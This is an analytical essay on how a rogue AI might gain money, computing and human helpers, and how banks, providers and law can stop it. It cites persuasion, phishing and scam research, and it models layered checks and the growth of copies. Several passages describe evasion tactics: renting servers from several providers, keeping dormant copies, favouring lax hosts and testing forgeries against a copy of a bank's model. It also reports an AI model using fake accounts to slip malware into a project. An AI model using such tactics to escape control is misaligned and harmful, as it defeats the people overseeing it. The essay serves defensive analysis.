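In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can get people to act, rather than only change their opinion of a policy. The study involved 14,779 UK adults and real petitions. To count as having signed, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation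 about something else.

In the first experiment, how much a version of the AI changed people's opinions was almost unrelated to how much it increased petition signing, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 versions. Giving people information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who disagreed with the petition or were undecided, but it increased signing mostly among people who already supported the petition. If recruiting helpers works the same way, a rogue AI would do better to look for sympathetic people than to try to convert its opponents.

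The last of the four experiments with human experts measured donations and gave a similar result. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers who had worked on the charity's campaigns raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

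The researchers paid people to have the conversations, and signing a petition or giving away part of a small bonus is a small sacrifice, so the results are a poor guide to whether someone would rent a server for a stranger. However, a rogue AI doesn't need to persuade the average person. If only one person in 10,000 would agree, an AI that contacted a million people would find about 100 helpers. An experiment with a few thousand participants would probably miss people that rare, and researchers couldn't ethically ask participants to help a real rogue AI.

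### Phishing and longer deceptions

Phishing studies measure whether people do something that could harm them. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that searched the web for information about each target and wrote them a personalized email. They divided 101 participants into four groups. Of those sent the AI's emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. Only 12% clicked the link in an ordinary phishing email.

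A much larger test found a lower rate. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to about 7,700 university employees. About 10% clicked on the AI's personalized emails, compared with about 4% for generic ones and 24% for the 99 personalized emails people wrote. The lower rate isn't surprising, because Heiding's participants were volunteers expecting marketing emails, while the university regularly trained its staff to recognize phishing. Czybik and colleagues also used small open-weight models that ran on a single GPU, so a leading model would probably have done better than 10%.

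Each personalized email cost about three cents, or roughly 30 cents per click. At a 10% click rate, an attacker needs to email 44 people to have a 99% chance of at least one click. If better training cut the rate to 4%, the attacker would need 113 emails, costing less than four dollars. Training can therefore protect many individuals but still do very little to keep an attacker out of a large organization.

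More patient deception may work better. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied scams in which criminals build a friendship or romance over weeks before asking for an investment. They interviewed 145 people who had worked in these scams, many of them victims of human trafficking. In one company, 87% of the staff worked on the early stages, finding targets and gaining their trust, almost entirely by text.

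The researchers then had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, believing that both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) did so for the AI, compared with four (18%) for the human. The sample was small, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced criminals. But the study is closer to a rogue AI's situation than the political experiments are, because the volunteers didn't know that an AI might be involved and had time to become attached to it.

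### Protecting people who have already been fooled

Some procedures can prevent harm even when a person believes a lie. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with AI-generated fakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee was deceived and made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million.

A call-back rule could have stopped this. Before making a large payment, the employee would have to phone the chief financial officer on a number already in the company's records. The scammers wouldn't normally control that call, so the employee wouldn't have to judge whether a face is real. The rule can fail if an intruder has already changed the number in the records or hacked the phone system. Employees also have to follow it when someone who seems to be their boss says there isn't time.

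Two-person approval forces an attacker to fool two people. If each would approve a fraudulent payment 20% of the time, and they decided independently, both would approve it only 4% of the time. But the second person may just trust the first, or may have been on the same fake video call. Online, the AI can also pose as the second person. The Anthropic model that tried to put malware into an open-source project used fake accounts to win a human's approval. The approvers therefore have to be people whose identities the organization already knows. Two-person approval also works against willing helpers, because an employee who wanted to give a rogue AI access would need a colleague who wanted the same thing.

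Banks use payee checks and delays to protect customers. In the UK, a bank compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account and warns the customer if they differ. The check helps when a scammer pretends to be a known company, but less if the scammer has an excuse ready for the mismatch or has opened an account in a matching name. Since October 2024, UK banks have also been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This gives the customer time to talk to a friend and the bank time to investigate the recipient. Capable AI could make these delays more useful by calling every customer whose payment is on hold. But scammers often tell victims what to say to the bank, so even a long call may not be enough.

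The best protection against password theft is to have people log in with something they can't be tricked into giving away, such as a physical security key. The key checks the website's address and won't log in to a fake site, however convincing it looks. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring such keys in early 2017. Czybik and colleagues recommend limiting the damage after someone clicks a phishing link, for example by requiring a second proof of identity and giving each account access only to what its owner needs.

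Email filters can remove some messages before anyone reads them. The university's commercial filter caught only one of the 3,949 test emails that passed through it. Language models may do much better. In the 2024 study by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 15%. At that rate, an office worker who gets 100 legitimate emails a day would have 15 of them wrongly blocked, and would soon turn the filter off.

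### Scam losses in the UK and Australia

National figures give some idea of how much these defenses achieve together. The UK and Australia have both made large, coordinated efforts against scams, with mixed results. The UK figures below cover authorized push payment fraud, in which a scammer tricks someone into making a bank transfer, while the Australian figures cover reported losses from all kinds of scams.

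| Period | UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier peak | £583.2 million (2021) | A$3.1 billion (2022) |
| 2024 | Just over £450 million | About A$2.0 billion |
| 2025 | £576.4 million | A$2.18 billion |
| Early 2026 | £316 million (January to June), up 22% on a year earlier | A$76.7 million (January to March, one reporting service only), down 17% |

In October 2024, the UK began requiring banks to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment scams, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. This gives both banks a reason to prevent scams. But LBC's *£576.4m lost to authorised push payment scams in 2025* (2026) reports that losses rose 19% in 2025. A 19% rise to £576.4 million implies a 2024 total somewhat higher than the £450 million in Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025). Cases also rose 25% in the first half of 2026, according to The Paypers'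 *UK Finance* (2026).

The reimbursement rules may still have helped. An independent evaluation found that UK policies on these scams reduced losses in their first year, and Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) puts the reduction at £73m. The rules cover only some payments, so losses on those payments could fall while the national total rose. The consumer group Which? (2026) pointed to sharp increases in scams using international transfers and transfers within the same bank, neither of which the rules cover.

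Reimbursing scam victims also does little to keep money from a rogue AI. Victims got back 65% of their losses in the first half of 2026, but a bank can repay a customer without recovering anything from the scammer.

Criminals seem to have responded to better security by targeting people instead. UK losses from unauthorized fraud, in which the customer doesn't approve the payment, fell 2% in the same period, and banks blocked almost two and a half times as much as criminals stole. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, believes these improvements are pushing criminals toward scams in which victims make the payment themselves. But losses to one such scam, in which criminals pose as the police, a bank or another organization, fell 12% in 2025, and UK Finance's *Over £600 million stolen by fraudsters in first half of 2025* (2025) partly attributes an earlier fall to education campaigns.

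Australia has done better. Its National Anti-Scam Centre opened in July 2023 to coordinate the work of government, banks, phone companies and online platforms. Scam losses in 2025 were 29.7% below their 2022 peak, though 7.8% higher than in 2024, according to the ACCC's *Continued action critical to combat fraud*. Losses reported to the Centre's Scamwatch service fell again in early 2026, according to its *Thousands of scam websites taken down* (2026). Legal duties on companies can't explain much of the improvement. Consumer Action complained in *Wrong direction* (2026) that the scam prevention law Parliament passed in February 2025 was still "gathering dust" more than a year later.

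These comparisons can't show what would have happened without the measures. Many victims never report a scam, and both criminals and banks got better AI over the same years. Still, the Australian figures suggest that coordination can reduce losses substantially without coming close to ending them.

Even if a country cut its scam losses by a third, a rogue AI would need only a tiny share of what remained. The average UK case in early 2026 involved about £2,300, or roughly $3,000. One or two successful scams of that size a day would pay for the 64 H100s that a leading model might need, not counting the costs of moving the money.

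### Who chooses the target

A scammer can choose whom to contact and how, while a defensive AI helps only people who use it and believe its warnings. In Australia, scam contacts by text message fell from 77,365 in 2024 to 29,058 in 2025, but losses from scams that began online rose 21%, according to MPA's *Scam losses rise to $2.18bn despite steadier reporting*. Scammers probably moved some of their work online because defenders had made text messages harder to use.

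The romance scammers studied by Gressel and colleagues also looked for people who had money and seemed lonely or trusting, and dropped those who kept expressing doubts. They then moved the conversation to an encrypted app, where the original platform could no longer monitor it. An AI could screen people the same way in every language at once.

Suppose 80% of people had a scam detector that stopped 90% of attempts. If an attacker chose targets at random, 28% of attempts would still get through, mostly to people without a detector. If the attacker could identify those people and target only them, the detectors would stop almost nothing.

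People who have a defensive AI may still not believe its warnings. Someone who has been talking to a scammer for a month may trust this new friend more than an app, especially if the scammer has predicted the warning and explained it away. A defensive AI would have to build trust before the scammer did. The conspiracy experiment suggests that AI can change a person's mind even after a belief has formed, but only if that person is willing to talk to it.

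Organizations have an advantage over individuals because they can make their staff use protective tools. A cloud provider can require security keys for all its administrators and scan every email they receive. These measures make it much harder for a rogue AI to trick its way into the most valuable accounts. They do less to stop an AI that wants someone to open a bank account or receive a parcel, because almost any adult could do that.

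### The privacy cost of listening

A defensive AI has to read or hear private conversations to catch a deception early. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a study of scam-call detection, divides a typical fraudulent call into five stages based on real cases, and the caller asks for bank details only in the fourth. A detector that followed the call from the beginning could therefore warn the victim before any money was at risk, while one that examined only the payment would have much less evidence.

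Phones can check calls for scams without sending the conversation to a company. Google's scam detector, available on some Pixel phones, analyzes calls on the device. It is off by default and beeps so that the other person knows it is running. Some people are uncomfortable even with on-device analysis. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) cites a study of similar apps whose title quotes a user who knew the data stayed on the phone but said they "still feel like being wiretapped".

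Monitoring everyone's messages centrally would cover people who never install such an app, but the drawbacks would be much greater. It would weaken encrypted messaging, which protects journalists, abuse victims and ordinary customers from criminals. Governments could use the same system to look for dissent. The system would also be an extremely valuable target for a rogue AI, which could break in and learn who was lonely, in debt or angry with an employer.

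The benefit might also be small. Gressel and colleagues tested three popular safety filters on romance-scam conversations, and none flagged any of them, because most of the messages were friendly and harmless on their own. Better AI could look at the whole relationship, but it would have to distinguish a scammer from a real new friend. It would find it even harder to recognize a willing supporter, whose conversations with a rogue AI might look like an ordinary discussion of politics or technology.

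Call-back rules, security keys and payment holds require much less surveillance than monitoring conversations does. A bank already knows who is paying whom, so it can delay a suspicious transfer without reading the customer's messages. Detection tools that people choose to run on their own devices could add some protection with a modest loss of privacy. The case for reading everyone's conversations is much weaker, because it would expose millions of people's private lives and a rogue AI could still approach someone through an unmonitored channel.

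## Whether one open route is enough

A rogue AI that finds one open route may still be caught as it spreads. Security experts often say that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time, which by itself would mean that closing most of the AI's routes achieves little. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, accepts the experts' point but argues that intruders face a dilemma too, because they leave many traces and a defender who notices any one of them can start to respond. The more machines an intruder takes over, the more likely someone is to notice.

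Both dilemmas would apply to a rogue AI. It could choose between several ways in, which is the advantage Bejtlich's opponents describe, but it would also have to complete several steps without being noticed, which is the disadvantage Bejtlich describes.

### Alternatives and sequences

Suppose a rogue AI needs only one of four things: hacked servers, rented processors, a bank account or a human helper. Suppose also that defenders have a 90% chance of blocking each one, and that the four chances are independent. The chance that they block all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the AI has about a 34% chance of getting at least one. To have a 90% chance of blocking all four, defenders would need a 97.4% chance of blocking each. Barten and Martin's single domain theorem describes this kind of case, where any one success is enough.

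Suppose the AI has to get an operation past five independent checks, each of which catches it only 30% of the time. The chance that it gets past all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so five poor checks are a fairly good defense against a single attempt but a bad one against many. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − 0.7⁵)²⁰, or about 97%.

Attempts are independent only if defenders learn nothing from the ones they stop. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the defense company Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven stages, from choosing a target to stealing the data. In its example, defenders block an attack at the delivery stage in December and find that it contained an exploit for a flaw nobody knew about. In March, the attacker gets past the earlier defenses with a new delivery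 method but uses the same exploit, which the defenders can now stop.

Suppose defenders warn each other after each failed attempt, making every check a tenth less likely to miss the next attempt. The AI's chance of getting past a check falls from 70% to 63%, then to about 57%, and so on. Its chance of getting through at least once in 20 attempts is then about 35%, compared with 97% without the warnings. Almost all of that 35% comes from the first ten attempts, so another hundred would hardly help.

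Hutchins and colleagues assume that attackers reuse their tools because new ones are expensive, but AI makes new ones much cheaper. The University of Toronto's experimental worm planned a different attack for each machine. In Mandiant's annual report, *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) advises companies to look for unusual behavior because attackers change their addresses and files so quickly. A rogue AI can rewrite its malware in minutes, but it still has to move terabytes of weights and pay for processors, and those needs are harder to change.

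### When the checks share blind spots

The 17% figure also assumes that the five checks fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this assumption matters. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent. If they always fail in the same circumstances, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them are useless. The paper is about ways to align AI, but the arithmetic is the same for a bank. If the five checks all missed the same cases, the AI would get through 70% of the time.

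Checks that rely on AI may well miss the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

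Copies of one model are even more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* found that ten agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the problem to software. If a company uses one model to write, defend and test its code, a flaw the model can't detect may survive all three steps.

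These studies measured exam answers and forecasts, so they don't show how often two banks' AIs would accept the same forged passport. But a rogue AI could make the problem worse if it were a copy of a model that banks used. It could test forgeries on itself until it found one it would accept, then send that one to the banks.

Defenders can reduce the risk by using different kinds of checks. A digital signature on a passport chip, a call to a number already on file and a limit on a new customer's spending don't depend on any model's judgment. Dung and Mai argue that a safeguard that fails in different circumstances from the others is often worth more than a more reliable one that fails when they do.

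Shared failures have the opposite effect when the rogue AI has alternative routes. If the four routes in the first example always opened or closed together, defenders would close all of them 90% of the time instead of 66%. Something like this could happen if every defense depended on whether the defenders' AI was aligned. In the other 10% of cases, the rogue AI would have all four routes.

### Whether copies multiply faster than defenders remove them

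A rogue AI that gets through once has a foothold, and whether it can build on it depends on how long its copies last. A simple model of population growth makes this precise:

N(t) = N(0)e^((g−d)t)

N(0) is the number of copies at the start, and N(t) is the number after t days. The gross growth rate, g, is how fast existing copies start new ones, and d is the rate at which defenders remove copies. The population grows if g is larger than d and shrinks if g is smaller.

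Suppose that copies would double every 10 days if nobody removed any, which makes g about 0.069 per day. If a copy survives for 7 days on average, d is 1/7, or about 0.143, and a hundred copies would shrink to about one in 60 days. If a copy survives for 20 days on average, d is 0.05, the population doubles about every 36 days, and a hundred copies would become about 320 in 60 days. The population holds steady if copies survive for a little over 14 days on average. Defenders therefore don't have to find every copy at once, but taking a week or two longer to remove copies can turn a shrinking population into a growing one.

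Human intruders currently last about that long. Kutscher reports that the median intrusion Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. At a constant removal rate, a median of 14 days means an average of about 20, as in the example where the population grows. Spies and North Korean remote workers went undetected for a median of 122 days. If an AI's copies lasted that long, removing them would only lengthen the population's doubling time from 10 days to 11. Brickstorm malware survived for nearly 400 days on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software.

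The comparison is only approximate. Mandiant's figures measure the time until someone notices an intruder, and removing the intruder takes more time. They also leave out intruders nobody has found. But a copy of a large model keeps expensive processors busy, so it should be easier to notice than a spy who logs in once a week.

### What the growth model leaves out

The formula describes averages, but a very small population can die out by chance. If copying and removal happen at random, the probability that a single copy and all its descendants die out is d/g. With 20 days' survival, that is 72%, even though the population grows on average. With ten initial copies, it is about 4%. Removing the first few copies therefore does far more to stop the population growing than removing the same number later.

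The model also assumes that defenders can eventually find every copy, but a rogue AI could keep some dormant in reserve. A dormant copy needs storage but no processors, so it produces few signs. If defenders removed a hundred active copies in one day but missed ten dormant ones, those ten could grow back to a hundred in about 33 days at the unhindered growth rate.

Some people who run criminal websites already keep spare web addresses. In December 2018 the FBI seized the addresses of 15 "booters", sites that sell attacks which flood a victim's website with traffic. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one booter moved to an address that had been registered in June and left unused until the seizure.

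Criminals also learn from being shut down. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) studied a later international operation that seized booters in two waves. Some operators gave up, and some promised to return but never did. Those who came back after the second wave got their new addresses working faster than before, presumably because they were better prepared. In the formula, such learning would lower d over time, while shared warnings would raise it. A rogue AI might also be harder to discourage than the booter operators, who could lose interest or worry about prison.

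Exponential growth can't continue for long, because suitable machines run out and, as Bejtlich argues, a larger operation is easier to notice. The formula is most useful early on, when the AI has a few dozen copies and defenders have only begun to look for them.

### How far one route can carry a rogue AI

Gaining resources through one route matters most if the AI can use them to get something else it lacks. Hacked household devices are a poor start because they are too slow to run a leading model. AI has also spread across such devices only in simulation. They could still give a rogue AI some influence, because platforms find it harder to block messages from thousands of home connections than from one data center. Small models can also write effective phishing emails, so the AI might use the devices to steal passwords and perhaps recruit a few helpers.

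Making money from the devices would take more work. To rent 64 H100s, the AI would need each of 25,000 devices to earn 15 to 24 cents a day, perhaps by hiding other criminals' traffic. It would then have to collect and spend the money, so a payment company and a computing provider would each have a chance to stop it.

Money is more useful because it buys computing, stolen accounts and people's time. It can often replace proof of identity for small amounts of computing, since some providers accept cryptocurrency and do few checks. An order for 64 linked processors would attract more attention, but the AI might not need to place one. It could rent an eight-processor server from each of eight providers, at roughly $480 to $770 a day per server, and each order would look like a normal one from a small AI company.

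This works better than renting 64 single processors, because most of the data stays inside each server. A large model might pass about 32 kilobytes from one server to the next for each token, so a one-gigabit connection could carry nearly 4,000 tokens a second. Each token would have to pass through all eight servers, so if every hop took 30 milliseconds, a single agent would produce only about four tokens a second. But hundreds of agents could share the servers, each working slowly on a different task. Limits on how many processors one customer can rent are therefore a weaker defense than they seem, unless providers share information about their customers.

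Splitting the model across eight servers also makes it fragile, because losing one stops them all. If each account lasts 20 days on average and the closures are independent, the first one closes after about two and a half days. To keep running, the AI would need spare servers, more false identities and a copy of its weights ready to load.

A rogue AI could avoid cloud providers by paying someone to buy graphics cards in shops and run them in a rented office. No provider could switch it off, and police would have to find the office before they could shut it down. Persuasion may be the most useful route because a willing helper brings a real name, a bank account and the ability to do physical tasks, all of which an escaped AI lacks. But one person can open only a limited number of accounts, so the AI would need more helpers as it grew.

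### Countries and firms with weak controls

A few careless providers can undo much of the work of careful ones. Suppose again that copies would double every 10 days without removals. Nine out of ten new copies start with providers that remove them after a week on average, and one in ten starts with a provider that ignores complaints, where it lasts a year. If every copy lasted a week, the population would shrink. Because of the careless provider, the total population instead doubles about every 77 days. That provider comes to host more than half of the surviving copies, although only a tenth of new ones start there.

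Better AI at the careful providers would not help much in this example. Even if they immediately removed every copy they hosted, the copies at the careless provider would keep making new ones. Comparable AI is also of little use to a company that doesn't want to know who its customers are.

The number of processors in such a refuge limits how much harm a rogue AI can do from it. A small provider with 200 processors could run only three copies of a model that needs 64, and heavily sanctioned countries have few processors to spare. A lax bank is also of limited use, because its customers can spend their money only where others accept it, and banks elsewhere can refuse its payments or examine them more closely.

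Law enforcement also has to work through the authorities in the country where the machines are. During the booter operation, one service had its servers and web addresses outside the United States, so the investigators left it to the local police. That works if the local police are willing and quick. If they take three months to act, an AI that doubles every 77 days will have more than doubled by then.

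### What defenders may tell each other

Shared warnings would help against most of these tactics, and US law now gives banks considerable freedom to share them. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects financial institutions from lawsuits when they exchange information about suspected money laundering or terrorism. On June 12, 2026, the U.S. Treasury published guidance stating that this protection covers information about suspected fraud. Banks can exchange internet addresses, surveillance footage and warning signs such as several accounts with similar identifying details.

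According to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026), a bank can share information with another bank about attempted as well as completed transactions, in real time, and without a reason to think that the suspect is the other bank's customer. A bank that caught a rogue AI's forged passport in the morning could therefore warn others before the AI applied to them in the afternoon.

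The protection applies only when both banks have registered, and participation is voluntary. Banks can share with foreign institutions only in narrow circumstances, and they can't reveal that anyone has filed a suspicious activity report. In American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, former bank regulator Daniel Stipano points out that no court has tested whether the law covers fraud. A later administration could also rewrite the guidance.

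A different law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, covers security teams and cloud providers. It lets companies share signs of hacking, and ways to stop it, with each other and with the government. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that the law protects these companies from antitrust claims and from liability for disclosing personal information related to a threat. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the law with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American phone networks. Investigators contained the intruders in the United States and passed information to 80 other countries.

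But Congress has let this law lapse twice since September 2025, and its latest extension runs only until December 11, 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House has voted to extend it through 2035 as part of the annual defense bill, which had stalled in the Senate. CNAS (2026), a security policy think tank, found that sharing slowed during the 2025 lapse but didn't collapse, and that companies consulted lawyers more often before passing on a warning. Another lapse would also threaten Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse that helps companies and agencies find and fix software flaws. Industry groups quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) say it depends on the law's protections.

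Neither law is well suited to a rogue AI that doesn't visibly hack anything. Suppose a cloud provider closes an account because the customer's identity was false, but finds no sign of hacking. The provider isn't a financial institution, so it can't use the banks' protection, and a false name may not count as a cyber threat. A bank that wants to warn a cloud provider about a suspicious customer has the same problem. Such warnings aren't necessarily illegal, but a company's lawyers may advise against sending them because the customer might be honest and might sue.

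Wider sharing would bring risks too. A rogue AI that broke into one member's systems could read the warnings and learn which of its identities to abandon. It could also send false warnings about honest customers, until members stopped trusting the system or closed thousands of accounts by mistake. Members would need to verify who sent each warning and check the evidence before acting on it. Comparable AI could do this quickly.
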